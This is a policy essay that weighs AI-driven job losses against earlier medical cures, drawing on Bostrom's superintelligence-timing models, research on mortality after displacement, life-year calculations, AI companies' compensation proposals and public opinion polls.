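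In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the Epoch AI essay on broad automation, says he would accept a one-year delay to AI if it lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay to lower it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medicine might have saved would die in those ten years.

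His total is too high. About 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in a decade, and AI could not have saved all of them. His conclusion may still hold, though. In a world of eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. The ten-year delay would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if faster AI would have prevented more than about 13% of the decade's deaths. By the same calculation, the one-year delay prevents 800 million expected deaths and causes at most 62 million.

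Barnett focuses on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years. That's reasonable, but the medical gains he expects are also hard to predict. Having a personal stake in faster cures doesn't always lead people to favour speed, either. In a discussion of *The costs of caution*, an essay about the same trade-off, one man wrote that he had thought about it while his wife was dying and still believed the balance favoured caution, even if people like her would not benefit.

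### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent decades warning about human extinction. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without one the disease soon will. Similarly, he argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might kill everyone, but without it everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

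His simplest model has four steps.

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. That is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30).
2. If superintelligence goes well, it provides treatments that reverse ageing. Everyone then keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years.
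3. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of this *x*.
4. Launching now gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

Even at a 90% risk of extinction, the average comes to 140 years, more than three times what people have now.

Nearly all of this result comes from the second step. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formulas under other assumptions. A discount rate of 3% means a year of life counts for 3% less for each year people have to wait for it. Diminishing returns mean an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The row for diminishing returns uses the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics.

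| If superintelligence goes well | Highest extinction risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
| 1,400 more years, with diminishing returns | 93% |
| 1,400 more years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| 60 more years | 33% |
| 43 more years | 7% |

The last row is closest to what AI developers usually promise. Ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most people saved from cancer later die of something else. Someone who expects cures for cancer but not for ageing therefore can't use Bostrom's 97% figure.

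### When to operate

In Bostrom's next model, people can launch AI immediately, never launch it, or wait while researchers make it safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of the people now alive die during that year. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer make up for another year of ordinary deaths. That happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and r is the speed at which the risk declines.

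His formula gives these waiting times:

| Extinction risk today | Risk falls by 1% of itself each year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2½ years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4½ years |

The best wait is often longest when safety improves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. The risk that remains at launch can still be high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best wait is almost nine years, and there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies after launch.

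Bostrom then considers factors that change how long it is worth waiting. Discounting the future usually favours a longer wait, because distant centuries count for less. A better quality of life after launch favours going sooner, as does giving extra weight to people who are badly off, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Once such a system exists, researchers could also study it directly and would probably learn a great deal quickly. Bostrom sums up the best plan in many of these cases as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system fast and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

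None of these models includes job losses. Bostrom refers only once to laws that make it harder to lay off workers, as an example of a policy that would probably slow AI down. He says that anyone judging such a law should know whether the delay is good or bad. He leaves most questions about who gains from AI out of the paper.

Adding job losses would hardly change his results. Suppose AI cost every person on Earth 1.25 years of life through unemployment, far worse than anyone forecasts. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 1,360 years would make up for that. But we learn little about layoffs from this, because a reward that large would outweigh almost any harm short of death. The comparison becomes difficult only when the reward is realistic, such as a cancer cure that arrives a few years early.

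### What did Bostrom's critics say?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom and Amodei for wanting to press on with AI development, though he credits both with a large influence on him. He objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Most of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

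Häggström also thinks that Bostrom measures well-being and neglects what people want. He expects that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000, and would think you were mad to ask. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

Häggström writes that the prospect of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. He also objects to Bostrom's statement that the paper takes the perspective of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström thinks this sets up a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics confront him, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one point of view.

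In replies to readers, Bostrom said he doesn't claim that counting only existing people is correct, but thinks it may be part of a correct view and is therefore worth studying alone. His earlier papers studied the opposite view in the same way. He added that voters and governments already care much more about people alive today than about people in distant centuries. He said the 97% figure is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy in one simple model, and isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. But he titled the paper's table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

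A small change in what people care about makes a large difference to how long they would wait. In the case above, the best wait is nine years, which leaves a 32% risk and lets people expect 774 more years on average. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to about 16%.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of extinction could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies would then score the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, a plan hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. His reply is fair,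 but it implies that adding up years of life leaves out something important. Any sum that sets patients' gains against workers' losses has the same problem.

Other readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely it is that medicine will extend life greatly without superintelligence. He does say that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could reasonably wait 50 years, because fewer of them would die in that time than in ten years at today's rates. His case for haste therefore weakens as specialised scientific tools achieve more. He also doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because trials and distribution take time.

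### The value of less cancer

To compare cures with lost jobs, we need to measure both. Economists often value health by what people will pay for it. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimated that permanently reducing American cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. These figures are present values, which convert benefits over many years into a single sum today, and they include benefits to Americans not yet born.

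The method assumes that people benefit from each year of life through both what they consume and their free time. In one of Murphy and Topel's examples, a man who earns $45,000 a year at the peak of his career values a year of life at more than $180,000, so his wage alone would badly understate what he would lose by dying.

At that value, even an unlikely cure can justify a lot of spending. Murphy and Topel calculate that an extra $100 billion for a war on cancer would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-five chance of cutting deaths by 1% and a four-in-five chance of achieving nothing. Supporters of the trade-off argument could use the same reasoning for AI.

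They should worry, however, that under this method the same extra year counts for more in a rich population than in a poor one, because people with higher incomes can pay more for their health. If AI permanently lowered displaced workers' pay, economists using the method would put a lower value on those workers' future health.

### Deaths after a layoff

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. The best-known American evidence is *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which matched the employment records of men in Pennsylvania with national death records up to 2006. Its main sample was men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 workers. The paper counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak.

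In the year after displacement, men's death rates were 50–100% higher than otherwise expected. The gap narrowed, but 20 years later displaced men were still 10–15% more likely to die in any given year. If this higher risk lasted the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men displaced close to retirement age lost little, perhaps because they could soon draw pensions and use Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

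Most people who lose their jobs do not die early because of it, and the increase in deaths looks smaller in absolute numbers than as a percentage. From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 in every 1,000 men who were not displaced.

Sick employees might be the first to lose their jobs, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, including the men who stayed, and found similar results. They excluded anyone who died in the year of the mass layoff, because the death itself might have been counted as a job loss. Lost earnings probably explain much of the harm. Displacement reduced long-run earnings by 15–20%, and the researchers used the usual link between earnings and mortality to estimate that this could account for half to three-quarters of the lasting rise in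 deaths.

Results from other places vary. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men with steady work histories, found that the sudden closure of a firm raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to four years and a Finnish one that found none. European workers usually keep their health cover when they lose a job, and often lose less pay. The early 1980s were also unusually hard in Pennsylvania, where many of the displaced men had worked in steel, so the American figures may be too high for a typical layoff.

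*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how much men's earnings fell after mass layoffs. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6% lost, on average, the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years' worth. Both figures cover the 20 years after the layoff and discount later losses by 5% a year. The sample included only men under 50 with at least three years in the job, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012).

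Neither study fits Amodei's forecast very well, because he was talking about entry-level office staff. A 23-year-old who loses her first job after six months has no long career to interrupt, so she may recover faster. But she may do worse if AI has taken over the other jobs she could have applied for, whereas the men in Pennsylvania had other industries to move into.

### A sum in life-years

A life-year is one year of life for one person. With it, we can put cures and layoffs into one rough formula:

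net gain = *p* × *t* × *B* − *N* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the cure arrives, and *t* is how many years sooner it arrives because of job-displacing deployment. *B* is the number of life-years the cure saves each year, *N* is the number of workers displaced, and *L* is the number of life-years each of them loses.

A complete cure for cancer would prevent about 600,000 deaths a year in the United States. If each of those people then lived another 15 years, *B* would be 9 million. With *L* at 1.25, the middle of Sullivan and von Wachter's range, a million workers displaced by AI would lose 1.25 million life-years between them. The cure makes up for this loss when *p* × *t* is about 0.14 years. If the cure were certain to arrive, deployment would have to bring it forward by about seven weeks. If it had a 10% chance, deployment would have to bring it forward by about 17 months.

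The next table repeats the calculation for larger job losses. Goldman Sachs forecasts a loss of 15 million jobs over a decade, and Amodei's 20% figure would imply a rise in unemployment of 27 million people.

| Workers displaced | Life-years lost | Break-even *p* × *t* | Years sooner, if the cure has a 50% chance | Years sooner, if it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.25 million | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
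| 10 million | 12.5 million | 1.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 15 million | 18.8 million | 2.1 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 27 million | 34 million | 3.8 | 7.6 | 38 |

Supporters of the trade-off argument can take some encouragement from this. Cancer kills people in enormous numbers every year, whereas each worker in the sum loses 1.25 years once. The case gets much stronger if patients abroad benefit too. Nearly 10 million people die of cancer worldwide each year, and at 15 life-years each, a cure for all of them would make up for 10 million displaced workers if it came a month sooner. (A fair count would then have to include workers displaced abroad as well.)

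The calculation also favors the cure. It assumes that one discovery ends all cancer deaths at once, although cancer is many diseases and new drugs spread slowly. If AI cured a tenth of cases, every break-even figure would be ten times as large, and for 10 million displaced workers *p* × *t* would have to be 14 years. On the harm side, the calculation counts only deaths among workers. A man who loses his career at 45 and lives to 85 may also have lost income, status and his marriage, but *L* includes none of these.

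We can add lost pay to the comparison by valuing years of life in dollars. At $180,000 per life-year, the 1.25 years come to $225,000 per worker. If each worker earned $60,000, Davis and von Wachter's figures would add $84,000 when unemployment is low and $168,000 when it is high. The break-even for 10 million workers then rises from 1.4 years to 1.9 or 2.4. But part of the lost pay is a transfer from workers to employers and customers.

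The sum also understates the health gains, because it leaves out the pain of cancer and its treatment, the grief of families and every disease except cancer. It may exaggerate the harm to workers too, since many of those displaced would be young, or live in countries where job loss has no clear effect on death rates. If *L* were 0.1 instead of 1.25, the gains would match the harm from even 27 million lost jobs with *p* × *t* of only about four months.

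None of this helps much without a value for *t*, and there seems to be no published estimate. Amodei's "compressed 21st century" would bring some cures forward by decades, but he was comparing a world that has powerful AI with one that doesn't. Finding *t* would require comparing two worlds where laboratories have the best models but only one world automates its offices quickly. *t* is how much sooner the cure arrives in that world, and it is zero if the cure arrives at the same time in both.

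### How fast should automation go?

In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that benefits it overall but hurts some people. Workers whose jobs disappear need time to retrain, move or retire. If a new technology arrives all at once, many of them become much poorer before they can adjust. Lehr and Restrepo find that a government can do better by taxing the technology at first, so that it spreads more slowly, and removing the tax as workers move to other jobs.

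A small delay in automation reduces output relatively little, because the first machines that a modest tax keeps out are those that were barely cheaper than the workers they would have replaced. Those workers keep their whole wage at the time they most need it. Lehr and Restrepo applied their formulas to the automation of routine jobs and to competition from Chinese imports, and found that a temporary tax was beneficial in both cases. They also concluded that Colombia should have opened up to trade much more gradually in 1990.

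Their reasoning holds only if the lost output is ordinary goods and services. If a tax keeps out machines that would have helped cure cancer, more people will also die because of the delay. A government could deal with this by exempting laboratories from the tax, unless their research depends on the automated offices.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine a different danger in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might do serious damage through misuse, and society learns only gradually whether it will. If it does, businesses that already rely on the technology may be unable to give it up. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should be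 adopted more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong.

They also find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually isn't enough, which supports treating hospitals and insurers differently. Unemployment isn't the harm in their model, though, and job loss is not much like a hidden defect that society discovers after a few years. We already know that it hurts people, but we don't know how many will lose their jobs.

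In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and they should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Once people are comfortable, they value another year of life more than extra consumption. The industry's supporters have recognised that longer lives are therefore a better reason than economic growth for taking risks with AI.

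Laid-off workers lose twice as much in earnings when unemployment is high, which is one more reason to roll out AI slowly. Suppose 10 million people earning $60,000 a year lose their jobs. If this happens in a slump, they lose about $1.7 trillion in earnings. They lose about $840 billion if employers spread the layoffs over enough years to keep unemployment low. The $840 billion saved is worth about as much as getting a complete cancer cure six months sooner, if each life-year is valued at $180,000. A slower rollout would therefore be worthwhile if it delayed the cure by less than six months, but not if it delayed it by years.

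## Who would gain, who would lose, and does the public accept the exchange?

Adding up life-years treats every gain and loss as if it happened to the same person. But a laid-off clerk loses her salary, a stranger with leukaemia gains years of life, and nothing obliges the stranger to help the clerk. AI developers have suggested many ways to pay people like her, but as of December 2026 none gives a laid-off worker a right to any money. Polls show Americans hope for the cures and fear the job losses. Pollsters seem not to have asked whether people would accept the job losses in return for the cures.

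### What the compensation test leaves out

Suppose a piece of software saves 99 people $1,000 each and eliminates a clerk's $60,000 job. The winners could compensate her by giving up about $606 each.

| | Each of the 99 winners | The clerk | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody repays the clerk | +$1,000 | −$60,000 | +$39,000 |
| The winners repay her in full | +$394 | $0 | +$39,000 |

The software passes the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test in both cases. The test depends only on the total, so passing it is no evidence that anyone has repaid the clerk.

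John Hicks had a sensible reason for not requiring compensation. Almost every improvement hurts someone, and a society that had to compensate each loser first would make few improvements. He expected that if society adopted every change that passed the test, nearly everyone would gain in the long run, because those who lost from one change would gain from others. This works if the losses fall on different people each time, but Amodei fears that AI will push the same people, those with less intellectual ability, out of one job after another.

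Cures make it harder to compensate people who lose their jobs, because a patient can't hand over part of her extra life. By Murphy and Topel's method, a year of life may be worth $180,000 to someone who has $5,000 in the bank. The clerk's compensation would have to come from those who gain financially, such as drug companies, AI developers and employers with lower wage bills. In practice, a government would have to tax them.

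American workers have been promised help with job losses before. Freer trade made goods cheaper and closed factories, and from 1962 a federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and income support to people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress later let the programme's authority lapse, and the programme stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, although imports continued.

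### Who gets the cure, and when?

Witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings tended to speak as if everyone would share the benefits, but few patients could pay the $2.2 million list price of Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment, without an insurer or a government. About six in ten Americans under 65 get their health insurance through an employer, so workers who are laid off can lose both their salary and the insurance that would have paid for a cure. Countries with public health systems also ration treatment, usually by deciding which drugs are worth their price.

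Workers can also be patients, since anyone can get cancer. How much a worker gains from an earlier cure depends heavily on her age. Suppose automating offices brings a complete cancer cure forward from 2045 to 2040. The table gives rough odds, at recent American death rates, that someone alive in 2040 would die of cancer before 2045 without the earlier cure.

| Age in 2028 | Age when the cure arrives | Chance that the earlier cure saves this person |
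|---|---|---|
| 23 | 35 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 40 | 52 | 1 in 140 |
| 55 | 67 | 1 in 40 |
| 65 | 77 | 1 in 20 |

Amodei's job forecast is about the 23-year-old, who has the least to gain from new cures. She may care more about her parents, who are probably in their fifties, and many people would give up a career to save their mother. But colleagues who keep their jobs have the same chance of saving their own mothers, so only the laid-off worker loses her job for a benefit they all share.

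The workers who lose their jobs may also live in a different country from the companies that profit. If software takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, an American tax on the software company won't help the agents there unless Congress sends the proceeds abroad. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 policy framework that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, but the framework deals with the United States.

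### What have the companies offered?

| Proposal | Amount | Who pays | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax (Amodei, May 2025) | 3% of revenue from AI models | AI companies | Each paid use | Not law |
| Progressive tax (Amodei, January 2026) | No rate | The wealthy in general, or AI companies | None set | Not law |
| Investment accounts for all (Anthropic, June 2026) | No sum | Government, perhaps with shares in AI companies | Start now | Law for children only |
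| Longer unemployment benefits (Anthropic, June 2026) | No sum | Government | About 10% unemployment | A weaker version has been law since 1970 |
| Basic income or an AI wealth fund (Anthropic, June 2026) | No sum | Possible taxes on AI use, capital gains or consumption | Unemployment above historical peaks | Not law, and Anthropic doesn't yet advocate it |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | A share of the fund's returns | AI companies, in part | Being a citizen | Not law |
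| Founders' giving pledge (Anthropic) | 80% of their wealth | The seven founders | None | Voluntary, for charity |
| Policy research fund (Anthropic, June 2026) | $200 million | Anthropic | None | Company commitment |

The token tax is the only tax proposed here with a specified rate, 3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* quotes Amodei as saying that the tax is "obviously" not in his economic interest, and reports that he thought it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion a year at that rate would require about $33 trillion in annual AI revenue, roughly the annual output of the American economy. If an AI company charged an employer $30,000 a year to replace a clerk who earned $60,000, the tax would be $900 a year. Sales that replace nobody would also raise revenue, but paying each displaced worker $30,000 a year would still require $1 million in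 annual AI revenue per worker.

Amodei called the token tax a reasonable solution in 2025. A year later Anthropic listed levies on AI use among the "candidate mechanisms" for the worst of its three scenarios, in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so on a literal reading even the 20% that Amodei warned about would be too low for that scenario.

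The framework is more specific about milder scenarios. At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic proposes an investment account for every American, building on those the government already opens for newborns. It concedes that these accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It also recommends wage insurance, in which the government tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. This comes closer than the accounts to repaying the losers. If it covered half the lost pay, a worker whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $7,500 a year for a limited time. The evidence on such schemes is encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany.

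At about 10%, Anthropic proposes monthly payments that would also reach people who can't find a first job. Ordinary unemployment benefits mostly exclude them, and young people have so far had the most trouble. At that point the company would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published alongside the framework, Amodei asks governments to slow job losses, with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and asks drug regulators to speed up approvals. These requests are hard to reconcile with the trade-off argument, because someone who thought the cures depended on the layoffs would be unlikely to ask for both.

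Anthropic's commitments are smaller than its proposals. Fortune (2026) reported that the $200 million will pay for research trials and evaluations of public policies. None of it is meant for the 208,000 people whose layoffs companies have blamed on AI, and divided among them it would come to about $960 each. The founders' pledge could be worth far more. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company is matching their donations. These pledges go to charities that the donors choose, which may or may not help displaced workers. Amodei also told billionaires that if they don't support a good version of a new tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

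The ideas OpenAI published in April 2026 include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder. Particle News, a news aggregator, says that AI companies would help finance a public wealth fund, and that unemployment benefits would grow automatically once AI job losses passed a preset threshold. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes a sympathetic case for the fund, arguing that a country should spread ownership of the machines because, if a growing share of income goes to their owners, everyone else will fall behind however hard they work.

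OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". It also offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's own models. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats the document as an advertisement from a company under pressure to go public. It may well be one, but a tax on AI earnings would still cost OpenAI money if Congress passed it.

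Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes two more ambitious schemes. Altman now prefers "universal basic compute" to fixed cash payments. This is much like the "compute budget" he suggested in 2025. A laid-off clerk would have to sell her computing power, or use it to earn money, before she could pay her rent. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME". Sending every American adult $60,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, half of what the country now produces. Musk is counting on robots to make the economy much larger first, but that doesn't help people who lose their jobs before then.

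Some politicians want to act sooner. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has called on Congress to tax AI companies by the token. In an article published by his office, he says the tax should slow job losses and pay for a public jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's. These aims partly conflict, because a tax that persuades employers not to automate raises less money. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory stressed the first aim at Harvard in September 2026, when he compared a token tax to taxes on carbon or tobacco. 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, also reports McCrory's estimate that in an extreme case workers' share of national income could fall from about 60% to 45%. The economy would then have to grow by a third for workers as a group to earn what they earn now.

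Nobody knows how much compensation workers will need. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) calls the size and timing of AI's economic effects highly uncertain and works through several scenarios instead of one forecast. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fix a sum today, but a company could still bind itself to a formula. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Under a similar contract, a company could start paying displaced workers when unemployment reached 10%, without waiting for Congress.

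### What do the polls show?

Some people might accept a risk to their jobs for the sake of earlier cures, and if enough did, the lack of repayment would matter less. Pollsters have asked similar questions, though not this exact one. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans saw benefits for medicine and expected job losses, though most workers thought their own jobs were safe. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported optimism about science, concern about jobs, and a preference for slowing AI development without stopping it.

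Anthropic paid for the largest of these surveys, which the polling firm YouGov carried out online, and published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes a later Quinnipiac University (2026) poll and three others, reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* for the Pew Research Center (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), *The AI expectations gap* for Anthropic (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), and *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* for Axios (Berkowitz, 2026).

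| Survey | People and dates | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Choose your top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 | 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, the most popular answer |
| Anthropic | The same people | Which of 20 possible harms concern you, and how much? | 64% worried about job loss, the most common fear |
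| Quinnipiac University | American adults, published 30 March 2026 | How will advances in AI affect the number of job opportunities? | 70% expected fewer |
| Yam and colleagues | 3,488 American adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Are you comfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment? | 60% uncomfortable, 30% comfortable |
| Sacher and colleagues | 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% of adults and 91% of staff said yes |
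| Berkowitz | Over 7,300 American adults, 1–26 October 2026 | Six statements about AI, combined into a score from 0 to 100 | 42, more negative than positive |

In Anthropic's survey, 64% of respondents feared job loss and 48% hoped for cures. These figures don't show that the fear outweighs the hope, because people could name only three hopes but as many fears as they liked, and Anthropic warns against comparing the numbers. Someone can also hold both views. To learn whether people accept the exchange, a pollster would have to ask something like, "Would you accept a one-in-ten chance of losing your job if it brought a cure for cancer five years sooner?"

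Americans are also less sure of the medical benefits than the executives who promise them. Yam and colleagues found people divided over whether AI would make patients' health better or worse, and only about three in ten thought it could improve access to care. Young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 81% wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans, even if the AI alone had proved more accurate.

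The 39% and 91% in the expectations survey show how differently the two groups see the bargain. Most Anthropic employees who responded believe that they are building something capable of great discoveries within a few years, whereas most of the public doesn't expect this by 2030. The employees may be right, since they see new models first. But a worker who doubts the discovery will see the exchange as a likely loss in return for a long shot, and her consent can't rest on someone else's confidence. (A Nobel-level discovery would also be some way from a cure.)

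Sacher and colleagues found that among both workers in general and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), American workers on average expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Persuading the public that AI is powerful enough to cure cancer could therefore make people more afraid for their jobs.

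Democrats and Republicans worry about job loss at similar rates, 67% and 62% in Anthropic's survey. They are more divided on AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Only 15% of people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Amodei admitted in August 2026 that the industry had a problem with trust.

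People normally consent to something before it happens, but Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that society has already struck a "Faustian bargain" with AI, because competition pushed companies and individuals to adopt it before anyone had weighed the costs and benefits. They contrast this with stem cell research, which moved slowly enough for people to debate it first. They also doubt that strict regulation would help now, since it would mostly stop good uses such as scientific research. Exempting laboratories would avoid much of that problem.

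### Would a cure settle the matter?

Teslo thinks that even a real cure would not ease the public's main fear about AI. She cites a poll suggesting that Americans now dislike new data centres more than new nuclear power plants. People complain about water, electricity and noise, but she suspects that these complaints express a vaguer dread that AI will make human beings unnecessary. Most people know that work gives them more than a salary, and when pollsters ask whether the response to AI should be well-paid jobs or income support, respondents choose jobs by a wide margin.

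In her view, technology leaders talk about cancer because modern societies still agree on how to value relief from physical suffering. These societies have become much better at discussing health and comfort than dignity or purpose, partly because religion and civic life have weakened. An executive who promises a cure is therefore addressing a subject he knows how to discuss, while the public is worried about dignity and purpose.

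Another poll supports part of this. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that Trump voters, swing voters and people who didn't vote preferred a government guarantee of a job to a basic income, although consistent Democrats leaned towards the income. Many of the people the companies propose to compensate would apparently rather have work than cheques. But people may also prefer jobs for reasons that have little to do with purpose, either because jobs pay more than benefits do or because a later government can cut a benefit, as happened to workers who lost their jobs to trade.

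Teslo also says less about what illness does to people. Cancer takes away agency too, since a patient in the middle of chemotherapy may have to stop working, depend on relatives and give up any plan longer than a few months. A cure would restore what Teslo says work provides to people who have lost more of it than most of the unemployed. Her argument is strongest against a future in which most people permanently have nothing useful to do, which is still a forecast, as American unemployment is 4.0%.

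Amodei agrees with her to a surprising extent. In his June essay, he wrote that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than their need for money. He is optimistic that people can find these things even if AI is better than everyone at everything, but he doesn't think policy can supply them directly. He says it can at most slow the job losses and support people financially while society works out the rest.

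### Can visible benefits win people over?

People have often changed their minds about a technology once they could see what it did. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, and that year more than half of Americans said they would use IVF if they were married and couldn't have children. If AI cured a common cancer, much of today's hostility to it might disappear in the same way, as Amodei seems to hope.

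In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work. Daily users may have learned what AI can't do or how to use it to their advantage, or they may have been more enthusiastic from the start. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

Benefits don't always win acceptance, however. Nuclear power has supplied low-carbon electricity for decades, yet Teslo cites it as a useful technology that people learned to hate. IVF also differs from office automation because the couples who took the risk were the ones who got the baby, and nobody else had to lose a job.

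The shipping container is a closer comparison. By 1960 it was clear that containers and other machinery would eliminate much of the work on the American West Coast docks. The dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in the machines in return for about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed wages, with no layoffs of fully registered workers. The members voted for the deal. They could bargain because they could close every port on the coast, a power that junior office workers lack. Even so, the guarantee excluded newer dockworkers, who were not yet fully registered.
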